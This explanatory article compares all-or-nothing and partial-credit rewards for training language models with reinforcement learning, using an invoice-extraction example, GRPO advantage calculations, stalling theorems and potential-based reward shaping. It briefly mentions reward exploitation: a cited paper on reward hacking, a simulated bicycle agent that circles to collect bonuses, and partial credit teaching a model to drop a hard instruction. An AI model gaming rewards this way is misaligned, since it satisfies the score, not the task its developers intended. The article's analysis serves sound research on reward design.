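# All-or-nothing versus partial-credit grading of multi-part outputs as a training signal

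## What are all-or-nothing and partial-credit grading?

All-or-nothing grading and partial-credit grading are two ways of scoring work that has several parts. All-or-nothing grading gives full marks if every part is right and no marks otherwise. Partial-credit grading gives marks according to how many parts are right, or how important those parts are. Contest juries have long had to choose between the two, and so do developers who use reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. In this kind of training, the model writes many responses, a grader gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely.

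Much of what these models write has several parts, meaning pieces that a grader can check separately. A program has to pass a set of tests, a reply has to follow several instructions, and a database record has fields. The grader may identify which three of twenty tests a program failed, but the training algorithm usually receives a single number, so someone has to decide how to combine the twenty results.

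### From a list of verdicts to one number

Suppose a model reads an invoice and fills in five fields: supplier, invoice number, date, currency and total due. The grader compares each field with the known answer and gives a verdict of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model gets everything right except the total, the list of verdicts is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). More generally, an output with n parts yields a list v₁, v₂, …, vₙ. A short program can produce the verdicts when the check is mechanical. For criteria such as tone, developers use a judge, another language model that decides whether the response meets the criterion.

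The all-or-nothing reward, also called conjunctive or binary, is the product of the verdicts:

$$R_{\text{all}} = v_1 \times v_2 \times \dots \times v_n$$

One zero anywhere makes the product zero, and the invoice earns nothing. The simplest partial-credit reward is the mean:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n}{n}$$

Here the invoice earns 0.8. In programming, the parts are unit tests, each of which runs the code on a known input and checks the result, so the average is the pass rate. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compare this pass-rate reward with a binary one that equals 1 only when the pass rate is 1. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, define the same two rewards for instructions. Their all-or-nothing reward is the product of the verdicts on each constraint,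 and their partial-credit reward is the average. They object that two responses can have the same average while failing different constraints. This is true, but the product discards even more information. Five verdicts have 32 possible combinations, which the average reduces to six values and the product to two.

Parts often differ in importance, which leads to a weighted sum. It is the usual reward for a rubric, which Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define as a structured set of evaluation criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard form:

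$$R_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{w_1 v_1 + \dots + w_n v_n}{\text{sum of the positive weights}}$$

Behaviors that the response should avoid can have negative weights, and the result is kept between 0 and 1. If the total counts four times as much as any other field, the invoice earns 4/8, or 0.5. A larger weight increases the penalty for failing a part, but that failure doesn't by itself reduce the reward to 0. Any additive reward allows compensation, meaning a response can make up for a failed part by satisfying others.

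The hybrid reward combines the product with the mean. *AdvancedIF* (2025), a benchmark and training method for instruction following, weights the two equally, which gives our invoice a reward of 0.4. Under this weighting, getting the last field right raises the reward more than getting any earlier one right. Going from three right fields to four raises it from 0.3 to 0.4, while going from four to five raises it to 1.

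A gate is a part that must be right before any other part earns credit. The trainer multiplies the summed credit by 1 if the gate is right and by 0 if it is wrong. If the total is the gate, our invoice earns 0, while an invoice with the right total and a wrong date earns 0.8. Some gates can tolerate one half-met criterion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge scores criteria on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward falls to zero if one essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more score between 0.5 and 1. The same reward has a second gate for format, which a response fails if it gets stuck repeating itself or mixes languages.

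Some parts of an output depend on others. For example, credit for explaining a diagnosis means little when the diagnosis is wrong. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a flat sum still gives credit for the dependent criterion in such cases. They replace the sum with a probabilistic graph of prerequisites, which is less strict than a rule that gives a criterion no credit unless its prerequisites are met.

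The remaining rule puts parts into groups and scores each group as one item, which is correct only if every part in it is correct. An amount in the wrong currency is useless to an accountant, so currency and total might form a group. The invoice then has four items instead of five, and with three of them correct it earns 0.75. The plain mean is the special case where each part is its own group, and the all-or-nothing reward is the case where all parts are in one group.

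All these formulas need someone to write the list of parts first. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* treats the choice of criteria and the choice of how to aggregate them as separate decisions, and its controlled comparisons hold the criteria fixed, but the two choices interact. Splitting the date into day, month and year gives the invoice seven parts, three of them from the date, so the date has more weight in the mean. The product stays the same because the date was right only if all three pieces were. A judge can also read the whole checklist and return one score without a formula, but then nobody can say exactly how the parts were traded off.

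So far this has been about one response. Training depends on what a model earns over many, so consider two models with different weaknesses. In case A the model gets four of the fields right 90% of the time and the total only 20% of the time. In case B it gets each of the five right 20% of the time. If errors in different fields are independent, the chance of a perfect record is

- in case A, 0.9⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.13;
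- in case B, 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003, or about one invoice in 3,000.

The average share of correct fields is (4 × 0.9 + 0.2)/5 = 0.76 in case A and 0.20 in case B. The table adds the other rules, using the weights, gate and group from above.

| Rule | One invoice, only the total wrong | Case A, on average | Case B, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0.13 | 0.0003 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
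| Weighted sum (total counts fourfold) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Hybrid (half and half) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Gate (total must be right) | 0 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Group (currency with total) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.16 |

The model in case A is not quite four times as good as the one in case B by the mean, but about 400 times as good by the product. Much of the difference between these ratios comes from assuming that fields are independent, which only the product requires. If the case B model read one invoice in five perfectly, perhaps the cleanly scanned ones, and got every field wrong on the rest, it would still be right 20% of the time on each field, and its all-or-nothing average would also be 0.20. Real errors presumably fall somewhere between full independence and this pattern.

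### Contests and benchmarks

Programming contests used both kinds of grading before anyone trained language models with them. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, each task is divided into subtasks with their own test cases. Under the 2026 rules, the score for a subtask is normally the minimum over its test cases, and the score for the task is the sum over its subtasks. When each test is pass or fail, taking the minimum is the same as multiplying the verdicts, so this is the group rule, which is all-or-nothing within a subtask and additive across subtasks. Contestants also keep their best score on each subtask, so someone whose first program scores 30 and 10 on two subtasks, and whose second scores 0 and 40, finishes with 70. IOI introduced subtasks in 2010, when its *Competition rules* listed them as a change from the previous year.

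The International Collegiate Programming Contest, for university teams, is stricter. Its judges accept or reject each submitted program, and a rejected program earns no credit, however close it came. Teams are ranked by the number of problems they solve, then by time, with 20 penalty minutes for most rejected attempts at a problem the team later solves. But counting solved problems is a kind of partial credit over the whole problem set, so whether a scheme is all-or-nothing depends on whether the unit being graded is the program or the contest.

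Both conventions are now used in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes checking mathematical answers by rule and running competition programs against predefined test cases. *MiMo* (2025), a report from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes DeepSeek's code reward as given only when a program passes every test, and offers two alternatives modeled on IOI scoring. Xiaomi's researchers had several models attempt each problem, measured how often each test was passed, and sorted the tests into difficulty levels. Their "soft" reward splits each level's points equally among its tests, so a program's score is a weighted sum of the tests it passes. Their "strict" reward gives a level's points only if the program passes every test at that level and at all easier levels. DeepSeek's scheme is not purely all-or-nothing either, since it adds a separate reward for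 putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags, which a wrong answer can still earn.

Benchmarks for instruction following commonly report both kinds of score. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built 541 prompts from 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. Accuracy per instruction is the share of all instructions that the model followed, and accuracy per prompt is the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction. Under strict checking, GPT-4 scored 83.57% per instruction and 76.89% per prompt. The smaller PaLM 2 S scored 55.76% and 43.07%, a gap nearly twice as wide. These prompts started out with only one to three instructions each, and longer lists would probably widen the gap.

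The same pair of scores appears under other names in newer benchmarks. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports an "overall" and a "micro" rubric pass rate on AdvancedIF, and a "hard" and a "soft" satisfaction rate on FollowBench. The two partial-credit rates, micro and soft, are not quite comparable, because the micro rate pools all criteria before taking the share satisfied, while the soft rate averages each response's own share. If a model satisfies the only criterion of one prompt and none of the nine criteria of another, the micro rate is 10% and the soft rate is 50%.

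In code the usual yardstick is all-or-nothing. It is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. To estimate it, an evaluator generates n programs, counts the number c that pass everything, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 16 programs are fully correct, pass@1 is 0.125 and pass@4 is 0.45. A program that fails one test in a hundred adds nothing to either score. Li and colleagues use pass@k even for models they trained on pass rates, so a model can be trained with one grading rule and evaluated with another.

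### Final parts and intermediate steps

The choice between all-or-nothing and partial credit is separate from the choice between outcome and process rewards. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward goes to intermediate steps, such as the lines of a calculation. The two choices are easy to confuse, partly because researchers describe both pass rates and step rewards as denser or finer-grained than a single right-or-wrong mark. The mean score over five invoice fields gives partial credit, but it is still an outcome reward because it is calculated only from the finished record.

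Grading steps does not require partial credit either. Shan and Shao list a process reward model, a model trained to score steps of reasoning, whose step scores are multiplied together, so one bad step can give the whole solution a low score. A trainer could instead average the step scores or reward each step as it comes. In principle, a trainer can apply any of the rules above to steps, final parts, or a mixture of both.

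### How a grade changes the model

The algorithm that turns up most often in this literature is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It has no absolute notion of a good reward and works by comparison. The model first answers the same prompt several times; DeepSeekMath sampled 64 responses per question and DeepSeek-R1 sampled 16. These responses form a rollout group. The grader scores each of them, and the algorithm computes the advantage of response i:

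$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the rewards. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, within limits on how much a single update can change the model. In the outcome version, every token (a word or part of a word) in the response gets the same advantage. If an invoice record has a negative advantage, training discourages the correctly copied supplier name along with the wrong total. DeepSeekMath also has a process version, in which the advantage can differ from step to step.

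The choice of reward affects this calculation. For example, a typical group of eight responses from the model in case A would have one record with all five fields right, five with four right, and two with three right.

| Fields right | Responses | All-or-nothing: reward, advantage | Mean: reward, advantage | Hybrid: reward, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1, +2.65 | 1.0, +1.88 | 1.0, +2.59 |
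| 4 | 5 | 0, −0.38 | 0.8, +0.21 | 0.4, −0.24 |
| 3 | 2 | 0, −0.38 | 0.6, −1.46 | 0.3, −0.71 |

All three rules make the perfect record more likely, but they differ in how they treat records with four right fields, most of which will have the total wrong. The mean makes these records slightly more likely, because they score above the group's average of 0.775. The all-or-nothing reward makes them less likely, by exactly as much as records with three right fields. The hybrid also makes them less likely, but not by as much as the worse records. A partial-credit reward can therefore reinforce a wrong response if the rest of its group is worse on average.

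Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the whole update equals σ times the difference between the average direction that favors the right responses and the average direction that favors the wrong ones. With k right responses out of G, σ is √(k(G − k))/G. It is 0.33 for the group above and would reach its maximum of 0.5 if four of the eight responses were right. If all eight earned the same reward, σ would be zero and so would the update.

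Dividing by σ also removes the effect of reward scale, so doubling every reward in a group leaves every advantage unchanged. If a group has no perfect response, the all-or-nothing half of the hybrid is zero for every response. Each reward is then exactly half what the plain mean would give, and the advantages are identical to those of the plain mean. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the same group would produce advantages half as large as under the plain mean.

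## Which improvements does each rule reward?

A model that reads invoices might learn to find the total, which is its weakest field, or it might stop making occasional mistakes with dates. Either change raises the average reward, but the grading rule determines how much, and training mostly follows the changes that raise the reward fastest.

### What one better field is worth

Let pᵢ be the chance that part i is right, and assume for now that the parts succeed or fail independently. The expected all-or-nothing reward is then P, the product of all the success rates, and the expected mean reward is their average. The value of a small improvement in part i is the derivative of each with respect to pᵢ:

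$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial p_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} p_j = \frac{P}{p_i} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial p_i}\left(\frac{p_1 + \dots + p_n}{n}\right) = \frac{1}{n}$$

Getting a field right increases the all-or-nothing reward only if all the other fields are right too, so the gain from improving a field is proportional to the probability that the others are all right. In case A, four fields are right 90% of the time and the total is right 20% of the time. Raising the total's accuracy by one percentage point adds 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 points to the all-or-nothing reward, while raising the date's accuracy by one point adds only 0.9³ × 0.2 ≈ 0.15. Either change raises the mean score across the five fields by 0.2 points.

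Percentage points are not equally easy to gain, however. A language model gives each option a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If the options are simply "right" and "wrong", the difference between their scores is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Raising the log-odds by a small fixed amount changes p most when p is near 50% and hardly at all near 0% or 100%, because the rate of change is p(1 − p). Multiplying the derivatives above by this rate gives the push on each part, meaning how strongly training raises its log-odds:

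$$\text{all-or-nothing: } P(1 - p_i) \qquad\qquad \text{mean: } \frac{p_i(1 - p_i)}{n}$$

In case A, the all-or-nothing push is 0.105 on the total, which is the weak field, and 0.013 on each of the other fields, a ratio of 8. Under the mean, the pushes are 0.032 and 0.018, a ratio of only 1.8. In case B, where every field is right 20% of the time, the mean gives each field a push of 0.032 and the all-or-nothing reward gives it 0.00026, which is 125 times weaker. Dividing one formula by the other shows that all-or-nothing pushes harder on a part when the chance that all the other parts are right is above 1/n, and the mean pushes harder when that chance is below 1/n. Here 1/n is 0.2, and the chance is 0.66 for the total in case A and 0.0016 for any field in case B.

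These figures leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. That division scales the pushes on all fields together, so the comparisons between fields still hold at least roughly, but the factor of 125 between the rules would change with group size.

The other rules fall in various places on the same scale.

| Rule | Case A: push on total | Case A: push on each other field | Ratio | Case B: push on total | Case B: push on each other field |
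|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0.105 | 0.013 | 8 | 0.00026 | 0.00026 |
| Mean | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.8 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Weighted sum (total counts fourfold) | 0.080 | 0.011 | 7.1 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Hybrid (half and half) | 0.068 | 0.016 | 4.4 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Gate (total must be right) | 0.147 | 0.004 | 41 | 0.058 | 0.006 |

In case A, counting the total fourfold rewards improvements much like all-or-nothing grading does. If accuracy on the total also reached 90%, all-or-nothing grading would reward improvement on every field equally, while the weighted sum would still reward improvement on the total four times as much as on any other field. The gate favors the total more than any other rule in the table does, because the other four fields earn nothing on the 80% of invoices where the total is wrong.

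The mean pushes hardest on parts with a success rate of 50%. If the model found the total on only 2% of invoices, the mean would push 4.6 times as hard on a field that is already right 90% of the time as on the total. The all-or-nothing reward always pushes hardest on the weakest part, though at a success rate this low all its pushes may be tiny.

The quantity p(1 − p) is also the variance of a right-or-wrong verdict, and *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that when GRPO works with a sum of rewards, its advantages favor the rewards with high variance. *GDPO* (2026) reports that if one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights the developers chose. Both methods normalize each reward separately. If a trainer divides each verdict by its own standard deviation, the push on a part becomes proportional to √(p(1 − p)), and the ratio of the push on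 the 90% field to the push on the 2% field falls from 4.6 to 2.1. *GDPO* also describes a stronger remedy, a gate that gives the easier reward only when the harder one has reached a threshold. With the gate in place, the weights have more of their intended effect.

Even when all criteria have equal weights, a judge that gives graded scores can also reward some improvements more than others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may correctly tell satisfied criteria from unsatisfied ones, but with a larger gap between the two scores for some criteria than for others. Suppose it scores one criterion 0.9 when satisfied and 0.1 when not, and another 0.6 and 0.4. Satisfying the first then adds four times as much reward as satisfying the second. Turning each score into a yes or no removes the imbalance but produces many ties.

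### Making up for a failed part

Gains on some parts can compensate for losses on others under the mean because it weights every part equally, at 1/n. Suppose training raises accuracy on the four strong fields in case A from 90% to 95%, while accuracy on the total falls from 20% to zero. The mean stays at 0.76, but the all-or-nothing reward falls from 0.13 to 0 because the model no longer produces any usable invoices.

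Under the all-or-nothing reward, correct fields can't make up for a wrong one within a single response, but across many responses, gains on some fields can offset a small loss on another. If the four strong fields improved from 90% to 100%, the success rate on the total could fall from 20% to 13% without lowering P. The offset is small because the success rates multiply, and a field at 90% can improve by a factor of only 1.11.

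Whether compensation is a fault depends on the use. If someone corrects every record by hand, each additional correct field saves them time, and the mean describes that saving fairly well. The mean works badly when some parts are essential, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out, and this is a particular worry in medical rubrics. The gate in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* is meant to prevent such compensation.

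Graded scores also allow intermediate options. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n scores, so a low score on one part lowers the combined reward sharply. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to modify molecules so that several properties meet their targets together, gives the slope of this mean with respect to part j's score as R/(n rⱼ), where R is the combined reward and rⱼ is the score. With four scores of 0.9 and one of 0.2, the slope is 4.5 times as steep for the weak part as for a strong one. C-MORAL also considers a smooth version of the minimum, in which part j has a weight proportional to exp(−k rⱼ). With k = 10, the weak part in this example would have about 1,100 times the weight of a strong one.

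A geometric mean is still zero if any score is zero. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a method for ranking lists of items, prevents this by giving each score a small positive floor. A higher floor lets strong parts compensate more for a failed one. With five equally weighted parts and a floor of 0.01, a response with four perfect parts and one complete failure would earn 0.40, compared with 0.80 under the plain mean and 0 under the product. *OneTrans-GSR* also cautions that geometric aggregation doesn't guarantee improvement on every objective.

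### Parts that depend on one another

The parts of a real output are rarely independent, so the value of fixing one part under all-or-nothing grading is the chance that all the others are right on the outputs where the fix happens. Take the version of case B in which the model reads one invoice in five perfectly and gets everything wrong on the rest. Teaching it to find the date on the bad invoices adds nothing to the all-or-nothing reward, because no other field on those invoices is right. Teaching it to read blurry scans adds the same amount under both rules, because each newly readable invoice goes from 0 to 1. If parts always succeed or fail together, both rules give every response the same reward.

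Parts can also compete, because reply length and room to think before answering are limited, so attention to one requirement may come at the expense of another. Suppose that checking the total more carefully raises its success rate in case A from 20% to 30% but lowers the other four from 90% to 85%. The mean drops from 0.76 to 0.74, while the all-or-nothing reward rises from 0.13 to 0.16. In general, the mean rewards effort most where it adds the most percentage points, while the product rewards it most where it adds the most relative to the current success rate. Something similar can happen in code, where rewarding programs that pass different tests may change the model in conflicting ways.

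Under the all-or-nothing rule, the model learns nothing from a prompt with an impossible part, even about fields it could improve, because P and every push are zero. A part may be impossible because the reference answer for an invoice's total is wrong, for example, or because a unit test is broken. The mean still pushes on the invoice's other four fields as before, with a highest possible reward of 0.8. This is useful if the answer key is wrong, but less so if two instructions contradict each other, such as a limit of 50 words and a demand to quote a passage of 60. In that case, the mean teaches the model to follow the easier instruction and ignore the other, when it might be better to point out the conflict.

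### Stalling at partly correct outputs

The derivation gave each field its own adjustable score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a separate score for each complete output. It analyzes policy gradient methods, a family that includes GRPO. These methods treat the model as a policy, meaning a set of probabilities over outputs, and adjust it in the direction that increases the expected reward.

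In their simplest setting there is one prompt and a finite list of outputs. The policy converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. The score of an output y then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,s(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

where π(y) is the current probability of y, r(y) is its reward and V is the current average reward. The bracket is the advantage, without GRPO's division by σ. Because the advantage is multiplied by the probability, a common output with a small advantage can gain faster than a rare output with a large one.

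Their illustration has five outputs. The best gets a reward of 1, a middling one gets 0.8 and three bad ones get −1. In one version, the policy starts with a 5% chance of producing the best output and a 50% chance of producing the middling one, so the average reward starts at 0. The best output's score then rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, while the middling output's rises at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, eight times as fast. The policy soon produces the middling output almost every time. If it reaches 99% middling and 1% best, the average reward is 0.802 and the best output's score rises at only 0.01 × (1 − 0.802) ≈ 0.002, so the policy hardly changes even though the best output still has the higher reward.

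If only the best output counted, the middling output would also earn −1, and the starting average would fall to −0.9. The best output would then gain at a rate of 0.095 and the middling one would lose at a rate of 0.05, so training would move toward the best output from the start.

According to the theorem, rewarding the middling output can delay success by any length of time if the best output's starting probability is low enough. This holds even if the middling output really is worth its 0.8. An incorrectly low reward can therefore be beneficial, hence the paper's title.

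The assumptions are restrictive. Training must follow the exact gradient in tiny steps, and the features that determine the scores must be orthonormal, so changing one output's score leaves the others unchanged. The middling output must also start with at least roughly 89% of the probability. In the illustration it starts with only 50%, but training still stalls, whether it uses exact gradients or sampled outputs.

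The proven gap also grows very slowly as the starting probability of the best output, π₀, shrinks, although "arbitrarily long" may suggest otherwise. With the middling reward, the time needed is at least of order π₀^(−14/13), and without it at most of order π₀^(−1). When π₀ is one in a million, the ratio between these bounds is about 3, ignoring constants. The actual ratio may be larger, since the theorem compares a lower bound on one time with an upper bound on the other.

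Exact gradients matter here too, because they include every output, however unlikely. A real training run uses only sampled outputs, so if the best output is never sampled, the all-or-nothing reward has nothing to reinforce.

In the illustration, the rewards start with a variance of 0.82 when the middling output earns 0.8, and only 0.19 when it earns −1, so low initial variance doesn't explain the stall. The variance collapses later, as the policy settles on the middling output.

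Partial credit below the current average is usually harmless because it produces a negative advantage. In case A under the mean, only records with four right fields could draw the model away from perfect ones.

### A test with pairs of instructions

Shang and colleagues then tried the two rules on language models. They took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same two constraints to each, both from IFBench, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the all-or-nothing reward gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with GRPO for 1,000 steps, sampling 96 responses per prompt.

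In one pair of constraints, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The model's initial success rates on these two constraints were far apart. With partial credit it learned only the easier one, while with the all-or-nothing reward it could learn both. In the other pair, the response had to include exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line. The initial success rates were similar, and both rewards worked well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern on other pairs.

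But with the all-or-nothing reward, the model learned both constraints in only about half of the Qwen runs on the unequal pair, and neither in the rest. The outcome varied even with the random seed fixed, because GPU computations aren't perfectly repeatable. Partial credit reliably produced about one satisfied constraint out of two, so the average over many runs would be about the same for both rewards. A developer who can do several runs and keep the best one would probably prefer the all-or-nothing reward, but one with a single run might not.

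The researchers also found counterexamples. In one pair, the response had to use every standard punctuation mark and mention at least seven names from a list. In another, it had to start with a verb and count from 10 to 50 while printing only multiples of 7. Qwen's initial success rates on the two constraints were again far apart, but it learned both quickly with partial credit. Under the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both constraints in one pair and failed in the other. Failures under this reward often occurred when the initial chance of satisfying both constraints was close to zero.

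Starting with a verb was part of one pair that stalled and another that didn't, so a gap between the initial success rates is not enough to predict a stall. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs for each model and reported those with representative behavior, so their results don't show how common stalling is.

### Why separate parts need not stall

In the derivation, the mean always pushes every part upward, but in the theorem, partial credit can push the best output down. Both results are correct because they differ in what the model can adjust separately.

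For example, a model's replies might satisfy an easy constraint 50% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, independently. Out of 100 replies, on average, one satisfies both constraints and 49 satisfy only the easy one. Partial credit gives 0.5 for each constraint satisfied. The table gives the initial rate of change in the log-odds of satisfying the hard constraint, among replies that satisfy the easy one.

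| What has its own score | Partial credit | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Each constraint | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Each kind of reply (both, easy only, hard only, neither) | −0.110 | +0.015 |

If each constraint has its own score, raising the score for the easy one helps replies that satisfy both constraints as much as replies that satisfy only the easy one. Partial credit for the easy constraint therefore does no harm, and the hard one improves slowly. If each kind of reply has its own score, the score for replies that satisfy only the easy constraint rises much faster than the score for replies that satisfy both, because the former are 49 times as common. As a result, the hard constraint is satisfied less often.

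Language models are somewhere in between, because their parameters affect many outputs at once. Shang and colleagues modeled this by giving some outputs overlapping features, so that changing the score of one also changes the score of the other. When the middling and best outputs were similar, the attraction to the middling one was weaker in their simulation, and the policy still reached the best one. The theory adds that when the two are very similar, a low reward for the middling output can, under suitable conditions, keep the policy from ever reaching the best one, because it also lowers the best output's score. When the features point in opposing directions, rewarding the middling output makes the stall longer, and from some starting points the policy never escapes.

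This may explain why instruction pairs behave so differently. A model can add a list of multiples of 7 without changing much else in a reply, so practice on replies that merely start with a verb may carry over, whereas putting every word in alphabetical order changes the whole reply. An invoice record with four correct fields shares most of its text with the perfect record, which should make a stall less likely, unless getting the easy fields right conflicts with getting the total right. These are guesses, because the language-model tests measured success rates, not how similar the outputs were.

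### Intermediate rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Researchers worried about rewards for partial progress long before language models. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), describes an agent that was rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal but not penalized for riding away from it. The agent learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. Klassen's simplified version has a penalty of 1 per step, a reward of 100 at the goal and a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward therefore earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so an agent with unlimited time earns more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal.

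Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards and equals 1 if there is no discounting. In the bicycle example, a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward gives a bonus of 3 on the way out and takes it back on the return, so the round trip costs 2, as it did originally.

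The guarantee follows from adding up the bonuses along a whole attempt. Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the result for an attempt of T steps:

$$G' = G + \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

G is the original total reward and G′ is the new one. Nothing the agent does affects the starting state s₀. If the potential at the end is zero, the total rewards of all attempts from the same start shift by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classic guarantee is for a potential that stays fixed during training. A judge that developers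 keep updating would not provide a fixed potential.

Plain partial credit breaks the condition that the potential be zero at the end. Suppose a model fills in a five-field invoice one field at a time, and the potential is the share of fields it has right so far. If it gets four fields right but the invoice total wrong, it has collected 0.8 in bonuses by the end. Potential-based shaping would take the 0.8 back, leaving a reward of 0, the same as under all-or-nothing grading, while partial credit lets the model keep it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a nonzero potential at the end biases the total reward and can change the best policy. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a drawback of setting it to zero: when only the goal carries a reward, all finite attempts that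 miss the goal get the same total reward. Its method keeps nonzero potentials at the end, giving up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same in exchange for faster learning.

A potential that is zero at the end would therefore change nothing for an algorithm that uses only the total reward, such as the outcome version of GRPO. The potential can help only if the algorithm uses each bonus at the step where it occurs.

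Breaking the condition doesn't always change which policy is best. A policy that gets every field right on every invoice earns the maximum under both the mean and the all-or-nothing product. When no policy can do that, the two rewards can favor different policies. Suppose one policy always gets four of the five fields right but never the total, while another gets all five right half the time and only two right otherwise. The first scores higher under the mean (0.8 versus 0.7), but the second scores higher under the all-or-nothing product (0.5 versus 0).

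*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) uses this exception for long reasoning problems. The method extracts a list of intermediate results from a reference solution and rewards the model for each one it reaches. Between steps, the reward behaves like a difference in potentials, but failed attempts keep the points they earned. Simply counting the results reached would penalize original solutions. An attempt that reached nine of ten listed results and then failed would score 9, while a correct solution by another route might reach only three plus the answer and score 4. Fu and colleagues therefore count a result as reached once the model has reached everything that depends on it, so a correct answer earns all ten points by any route. They prove that the best policies are then the same as under the all-or-nothing reward,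 provided that some policy is practically certain to reach the goal.

All these guarantees concern the optimal policy, which training may take a very long time to reach. Shang and colleagues point out that a reward can rank policies correctly and still slow training, while one that changes the ranking can speed it up.

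## How much can a model learn when most attempts fail?

GRPO compares the rewards of responses within a rollout group, so the model learns nothing from a group whose responses all earn the same reward. Such groups are a particular problem for all-or-nothing grading, because an invoice record with four correct fields and one wrong one earns the same 0 as a record with no correct fields.

### The odds that a group carries a signal

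Let P be the chance that a response to a given prompt is fully right. A group of G independent responses is all right with probability P^G and all wrong with probability (1 − P)^G, so the chance that it contains both kinds is

$$1 - P^G - (1 - P)^G$$

For the invoice models, P is about 0.13 in case A and 0.0003 in case B.

| Responses per group | Case A: chance of a signal | Case B: chance of a signal |
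|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.005 |
| 64 | over 0.99 | 0.02 |

With groups of 16, the case B model learns from about one prompt in 200. If records were graded by their mean field score, almost every group would provide a training signal, because the records differ in how many fields are correct.

P has to be the success rate on one prompt, because an average over many prompts can mislead. A model that reads clean scans perfectly and gets every field wrong on the rest might average 20%, but all the attempts in each group would get the same score, so neither all-or-nothing nor partial-credit grading would produce a signal.

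Suppose a group of 16 contains one perfect record. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the perfect record gets an advantage of 3.87. Each failure gets −0.26, whether it had four fields right or none. In general, a right response gets an advantage of √(n₋/n₊), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of right and wrong responses. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that this formula doesn't include the content of the response, so a lucky guess gets as large an advantage as a well-reasoned answer.

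### Zero-signal groups in training runs

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B to write programs, sampling a group of ten responses per problem. Under the all-or-nothing reward, typically 60 to 70% of groups carried no signal. A calibrated form of partial credit kept that share below 25% for most of training. But reducing the share doesn't guarantee a better model. Using the plain pass rate as the reward also reduced it, yet the resulting model scored lower than the one trained on the all-or-nothing reward.

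The problem also occurs outside code. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, used exact-match rewards and groups of eight. On mathematics, 54% of groups carried no signal for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 47% for a 4-billion-parameter model. On logic puzzles, the figures were 63% and 57%.

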